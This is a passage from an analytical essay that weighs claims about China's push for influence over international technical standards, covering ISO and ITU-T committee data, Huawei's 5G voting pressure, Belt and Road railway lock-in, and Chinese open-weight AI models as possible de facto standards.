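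The surge came, at least in numbers, with China submitting 505 proposals for new international standards in 2025, 15.8% more than the year before. The number of international standards it led rose by 26.7%. The Belt and Road passage also produced results. Countries such as Chile, Ecuador and Nigeria have adopted 35 Chinese automotive standards, according to an official quoted in SESEC's *Translation of SAMR Press Conference on Manufacturing Standardization* (2025).

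A defender of Picarsic and de La Bruyère could rely mainly on these facts. They had predicted a national strategy, and China issued one with the Party's highest authority and a documented link to the project they had named. It included cooperation on standards along the Belt and Road, and ministries followed it with action plans for the technologies that worried Washington. A defender could add that a plan can have large effects abroad without being aimed mainly there, which Carnegie's analysis accepted. This defense supports their general warning well, but it gives less support to their forecast of the document's contents, because a reader of the Horizon report would not have expected so much about farming, public services and adopting other people's standards.

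De La Bruyère returned to the subject in March 2022, five months after the Outline was published, with the chapter "Setting the Standards: Locking in China's Technological Influence" in a National Bureau of Asian Research report that she helped edit. The title indicates that she still held the idea of lock-in. Neither she nor Picarsic is known to have publicly revised the 2020 reading or answered the Carnegie articles.

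## Whether Beijing could carry out such a plan abroad

Most critics of the Washington view accepted that Beijing wanted more influence over the world's technical standards but doubted that it could get much. If they were right, Picarsic and de La Bruyère could have read Beijing's intentions correctly and still overestimated the danger.

Wilson made this case before the Outline appeared, in a post for the Council on Foreign Relations, an American foreign-policy institute. Wilson described announcements such as China Standards 2035 as part inspirational, part aspirational and part "chest-puffing propaganda". Chinese subsidies rewarded the number of contributions to standards bodies rather than their quality, and Wilson thought officials in Washington had mistaken quantity for quality. But Wilson testified to the USCC that the system within China had the most government direction and was the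 least open to foreigners.

Like Horizon, Wilson was guessing at the contents of a plan that had not yet been published. Wilson assumed it would set benchmarks, such as a higher number of Chinese standards turned into international ones, but the Outline contains no such target.

The critics' argument has three premises:

- Standards bodies decide by consensus, so no single country can force a standard through.
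- Nobody has to use the standard that results.
- Companies ignore standards that serve them badly.

### The DigiChina forum

In December 2021 DigiChina, a Stanford University project on Chinese technology policy, asked specialists what was and was not a "big deal" about China and standards. DigiChina's *Chinese Involvement in International Technical Standards* (2021) contains three answers, all from people outside Stanford who spoke only for themselves. The editor's introduction mentions the Outline as background, but none of the respondents analysed its text or named Picarsic.

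Patrick Lozada of the Telecommunications Industry Association, an American trade group, stressed that few standards matter for security or human rights. One ISO committee, for example, sets minimum requirements for milking machines. Huawei and other Chinese organizations had proposed New IP, a redesign of the basic rules for sending data over the internet. Lozada did consider that proposal a threat, because it would have moved the internet towards state control.

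Helen Toner of CSET argued that 5G had misled people about standards in general. Toner gave four reasons why 5G was an exception:

- Mobile networks have to work together worldwide, so opting out of the common standard is very hard.
- Earlier generations of mobile technology had settled where and how the work would be done.
- The 5G standards were useful only as one complete package.
- Chinese companies began the talks with a clear technological lead.

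Toner thought the Chinese lead was perhaps the most important of these, and that such a lead was rare in other fields. Artificial intelligence looked quite different, with many technologies, many possible standards bodies and no precedent for which bodies companies would follow. Toner expected most Chinese state involvement to produce worse standards and bring Beijing little geopolitical gain.

Tim Rühlig of the German Council on Foreign Relations partly supported the worry. Rühlig thought only a tiny share of Chinese standards reflected authoritarian values, but that those few could have a large effect abroad because people stop questioning a standard once it is in use. A country could also exploit weaknesses in a standard it had promoted. Rühlig was most concerned that China would sell infrastructure along the Belt and Road together with its own standards, and that the resulting lock-in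 would become political dependence.

Both sides had interests in the debate. Wilson and Lozada worked for industry associations that wanted companies to stay in charge of standards, and Wilson's post also includes a complaint about American tariffs. Horizon sells analysis of China, which is worth more to clients who think China is a serious threat. These interests are a good reason to look at what has happened in the committees, though they don't prove either side wrong.

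### Consensus in practice

Congress had ordered NIST to study Chinese influence in standards bodies, and NIST asked for public comments. *How U.S. Businesses View China’s Growing Influence in Tech Standards* (Feldgoise and Sheehan 2021) reviewed the comments from 15 American private-sector organizations, most of them industry associations. One organization described a specific case of undue Chinese influence, and two others asserted that such influence existed but gave no example.

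This is useful evidence, though Sheehan and Feldgoise later pointed out that organizations may have kept quiet for fear of retaliation in China or an overreaction in Washington. The organizations also wanted things from the government. Twelve of the 15 asked for subsidies to attend meetings, and ten wanted a broader exemption from export controls, which had led many American companies to leave working groups where Huawei was active. An association that wants permission to take part in working groups with Huawei has little reason to dwell on Huawei's conduct in them. Lozada's association was one of the 15, so the forum and the review are not fully independent.

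The best-known reports of pressure concern Huawei. In 2016 members of 3GPP had to choose between two methods of encoding data for 5G, one from Huawei and one from the American company Qualcomm. The representative of Lenovo, a Chinese computer maker, voted for Qualcomm's method. Laura Bate of the Cyberspace Solarium Commission told Defense One (2021) that Lenovo soon faced an "epic backlash".

Electronics India's *From lightbulbs to 5G, China battles West for control of vital technology* gives more detail and appears to reproduce a Wall Street Journal investigation from February 2021. In it, a Huawei researcher said Huawei officials had let executives of other Chinese companies know that they expected their support. The meeting ended after midnight with a compromise that adopted both methods. A year later, a Huawei candidate ran against one from Qualcomm to lead an important working group,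 and the chairman told Chinese representatives not to take their phones into the voting booths. Delegates from other Chinese companies reportedly confirmed the suspicion that they had to prove how they had voted.

These accounts show serious pressure, but they trace it to Huawei, not a ministry. Lenovo's vote also shows that Chinese companies do not automatically act together, and in the contest over encoding, the pressure won Huawei only half of what it wanted. Tews and Hogg (2025), in *If the U.S. Doesn’t Set Global Tech Standards, China Will*, state as fact that Chinese officials vote as a bloc, but give no example. Ferreira Gomes, Okano-Heijmans and colleagues (2025) offer better support in *Standardisation with Chinese Characteristics?*. European and other practitioners told them that participants do align their votes, although the rules forbid it.

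*A New “Great Game”?* (2022), by Exovera, is the study that Congress had ordered. Exovera belongs to an American defence contractor, so it too is in a business that benefits from concern about China. The study reports that the vast majority of industry experts trust the rules of ISO and IEC to stop any one country from dominating. The exception is ITU-T, the part of the ITU that writes telecommunications standards.

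In 2021 Chinese organizations sponsored or co-sponsored 53% of all submissions to ITU-T's study groups, compared with roughly a tenth for American organizations. They did best where the rules did not limit numbers. China held only one study-group chair in the period that began in 2022, but between 2017 and 2021 it had a leader or deputy on 56 of the 81 working-level questions. Only two of ITU-T's 2,766 work items between 2017 and 2022 ended as "not approved", although members dropped or postponed others. Wilson's description of experts weeding out weak proposals therefore does not fit ITU-T well.

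Yet New IP failed in ITU-T. In December 2020 the responsible study group voted not to accept any work on it and banned further discussion until March 2022. The United States, which usually puts little effort into ITU-T, had worked with partners to stop the proposal. Consensus seems to protect a standards body when enough members pay attention.

A country can sometimes gain the leadership of international standards work by joining early and staying involved. In 2013 China proposed that ISO and IEC study standards for smart cities, which use sensors and data to run urban services. A Chinese expert led the study group, and when a permanent working group followed in 2015, Chinese experts took every leadership post and still held them all in 2022. Exovera found no rule-breaking in how China gained these posts.

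Rühlig's point about hidden weaknesses is harder to assess. Exovera found that a centre under China's Ministry of State Security, an intelligence agency, had helped lead work on an ISO/IEC standard for quantum key distribution, a way of sharing encryption keys. It could find almost nothing about what the centre had contributed, because ISO does not publish who wrote its standards. Industry experts thought sabotage of a standard unlikely.

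### Committee posts

Each ISO committee has a secretariat that organizes its work. One of the national members holds it, and ISO publishes which country that is. According to the US-China Business Council (2021), people in leadership positions can influence the agenda, how members discuss it and how much time each item gets. Holding a secretariat therefore gives a country some control over the discussion, but no extra vote.

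Sheehan and Feldgoise ranked China third for committee participation in 2021, while SESEC's *Participation in ISO* ranked it first. The two almost agree on secretariats, and the number has risen a good deal since:

| Date | ISO committees with Chinese participation | Secretariats held by China | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2012 | No figure | 51 | Exovera |
| 2021 | 668 | 69 | Sheehan and Feldgoise |
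| November 2021 | 732 | 68 | SESEC |
| July 2022 | No figure | 76 | Exovera |
| March 2025 | 778 | 90 | Ferreira Gomes and colleagues |
| Early 2026 | 99% of technical work | 104 | SESEC |

The number of secretariats China holds rose by about half, from 68 to 104, in a little over four years. In March 2025 Germany had 134 and the United States had 92, down from 119 in 2012. China's 104 in 2026 reportedly ranked fourth in the world, but only Germany had more than that a year earlier, so the 2025 and 2026 counts probably follow different rules. The United States Studies Centre's *Standards Development Organisations in an era of strategic competition* (2024) finds that China has become the most active participant across ISO and IEC combined.

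China's role has thus grown beyond what Sheehan and Feldgoise described for 2021, but China still does not dominate ISO. Sergio Mujica, ISO's secretary-general, told China Daily in July 2025 that China led around 10% of the technical committees. Li Aixian, the former vice-president of China's standards institute, still complained of "limited global influence" in material that SESEC presented in April 2026. By Li's count, the United States has held senior ISO posts eight times as often as China, Germany six times and Japan five. Only about 20 international industry standards bodies originated in China, and few foreigners take part in them.

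Official totals of the international standards China has led should be read with some caution. SESEC's *Major Outcomes of China’s International Standardization During 14th Five-Year Plan*, a summary of a November 2025 Chinese press briefing, gives both 1,079 and 532 as the total for the same five years and does not explain the difference.

### How voluntary standards are

China's history supports the premise that companies can ignore a standard. In the late 1990s China developed TD-SCDMA, a standard for third-generation mobile phones. The ITU approved it as a candidate in 2000 and 3GPP accepted it in 2001, but Ferreira Gomes and colleagues note that it never caught on worldwide.

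China also tried compulsion in 2003, when it planned to require WAPI, its own security method for wireless networks, in every device sold in the country. Zhu, Sinkkonen and Mattlin recount in *Strategic technology competition revisited* that foreign governments and companies objected, and China compromised. Wi-Fi became the standard in China too, although WAPI is still mandatory in places such as government departments.

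Voluntary standards can become mandatory, however. At the DigiChina forum, Toner cited Apple's Lightning cable to show that a company could decline a common standard, USB-C. A year later the European Union made USB-C charging compulsory for phones and tablets from 2024 and for laptops from 2026. An industry group had written the specification and the IEC had adopted it before European legislators made it law. A country that shapes an international standard may therefore influence later regulations that companies must follow.

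World trade rules make this more likely, because they encourage governments to base their regulations on international standards. Sheehan and Feldgoise describe how China could exploit this at home by getting a Chinese standard through ITU-T, requiring it in the Chinese market, and defending the requirement as an international norm. Foreign companies could ignore the standard everywhere except in China.

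Refusing a standard can hurt sales even when no law requires compliance. Rühlig (2023) told the USCC in *Transatlantic tech de-risking from China* that a product that does not comply risks being confined to a niche. Sheehan and Feldgoise accept that leaving the common 5G standard would be difficult. The critics' premise is weaker for networks than for technologies that work well on their own.

### Lock-in along the Belt and Road

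A poor country that buys a railway on credit may have less choice of standards than a phone maker. Chinese railway companies often require Chinese standards in their financing packages, according to Sheehan and Feldgoise. If only Chinese companies make equipment to those standards, the buyer will depend on them for maintenance. Sheehan and Feldgoise found few documented cases beyond a handful of railways, though they said others might have gone unreported. China has signed many agreements on recognizing standards, but Chinese experts told them that these have "no substance".

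Exovera is more alarmed. It concludes that China has already locked "large swathes of the globe" into its standards. Its main example is an estimate that Huawei built about 70% of Africa's 4G networks. Although that figure is good evidence of dependence on a supplier, it is weak evidence of dependence on Chinese standards, because 4G is an international standard and other manufacturers also build equipment for it. An African operator may find it expensive to replace Huawei, but the expense comes from the equipment already installed.

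Newer evidence strengthens the railway cases. At the November 2025 briefing, China listed eight foreign railway projects that use Chinese standards, including the China-Laos railway and Indonesia's Jakarta-Bandung high-speed line. The standards used in Indonesia cover signalling and the connections between carriages, where changing supplier could be difficult. China also counted 65 cooperation documents on standards with 48 Belt and Road countries. As a result, 44 of these countries recognize a Chinese standard for iron pipe fittings, which makes the fittings easier to export. The briefing is an official list of successes with no information on whether any buyer has tried to change supplier, so it cannot settle how strong the lock-in is.

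Ferreira Gomes and colleagues also suggest that countries that have adopted Chinese standards are more likely to support them in international bodies, so sales abroad would help China win votes there. This is plausible, but they offer no voting records to test it, and neither ISO nor the ITU publishes any.

### After 5G

Toner's claim that Chinese companies rarely lead is now the least accurate of the 2021 judgments. Zhu and colleagues list electric vehicles, batteries, robotics and AI among the fields in which China has become a technological leader. Some of this strength now shows in international standards. China led the development of the first standards for a type of silicon battery material that can store more energy and for robots that care for the elderly.

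6G, the next mobile generation, will probably repeat much of the 5G pattern, since it also needs worldwide agreement on one set of standards and the standards bodies are already in place. In September 2024 the ITU approved three Chinese proposals on 6G as candidates for further study. 3GPP, where companies from many countries compete, will write the detailed specifications, so the ITU's approval gives China an early position but not control.

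Chinese companies do not lead in AI as clearly as they did in 5G, but they make the best open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters so that anyone can download and run them. In late 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek released one, V3, that performed about as well as OpenAI's ChatGPT at a much lower cost. Zhu and colleagues expect the low price and easy access to spread Chinese AI products further. The strongest models overall are still American, and the best Chinese ones are some months behind, but Toner's expectation that Western companies would usually be at least as strong no longer holds for open-weight models.

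Wide use of an AI model can make it a de facto standard, one that spreads through the market without a committee's approval. Developers write tools for the model, staff learn its habits, and switching becomes more expensive. Zhu and colleagues think Beijing promotes open-source AI partly to draw foreign developers into a system centred on China. They also think weaknesses in basic research still limit Chinese companies' chances of setting such standards beyond particular applications.

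The comparison with 5G fails because a downloaded AI model is easier to replace than network equipment. A mobile operator has to send engineers to thousands of masts to replace its equipment, whereas a company running a downloaded model can test a rival on the same tasks within days. The company also keeps its copy even if Beijing forbids further exports. The developer could withhold later versions, which would matter because AI develops so quickly, but that leverage is much weaker than Horizon's theory of platforms requires. Toner's point that AI has no single set of standards also still applies.

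Market adoption now looks like the more important route to influence. TD-SCDMA failed for lack of foreign users even though the committees had approved it, and Chinese open-weight models have spread without any committee's approval. Market adoption and committee work also support each other. A study for the USCC counted 398 reported exports of Chinese smart-city technology to 106 countries, and Exovera thinks this experience gave Chinese experts authority in the smart-city working group. Restrictions on Chinese technology in the United States and parts of Europe limit market adoption, and Zhu and colleagues find that Beijing is directing more of its standards diplomacy towards developing countries.
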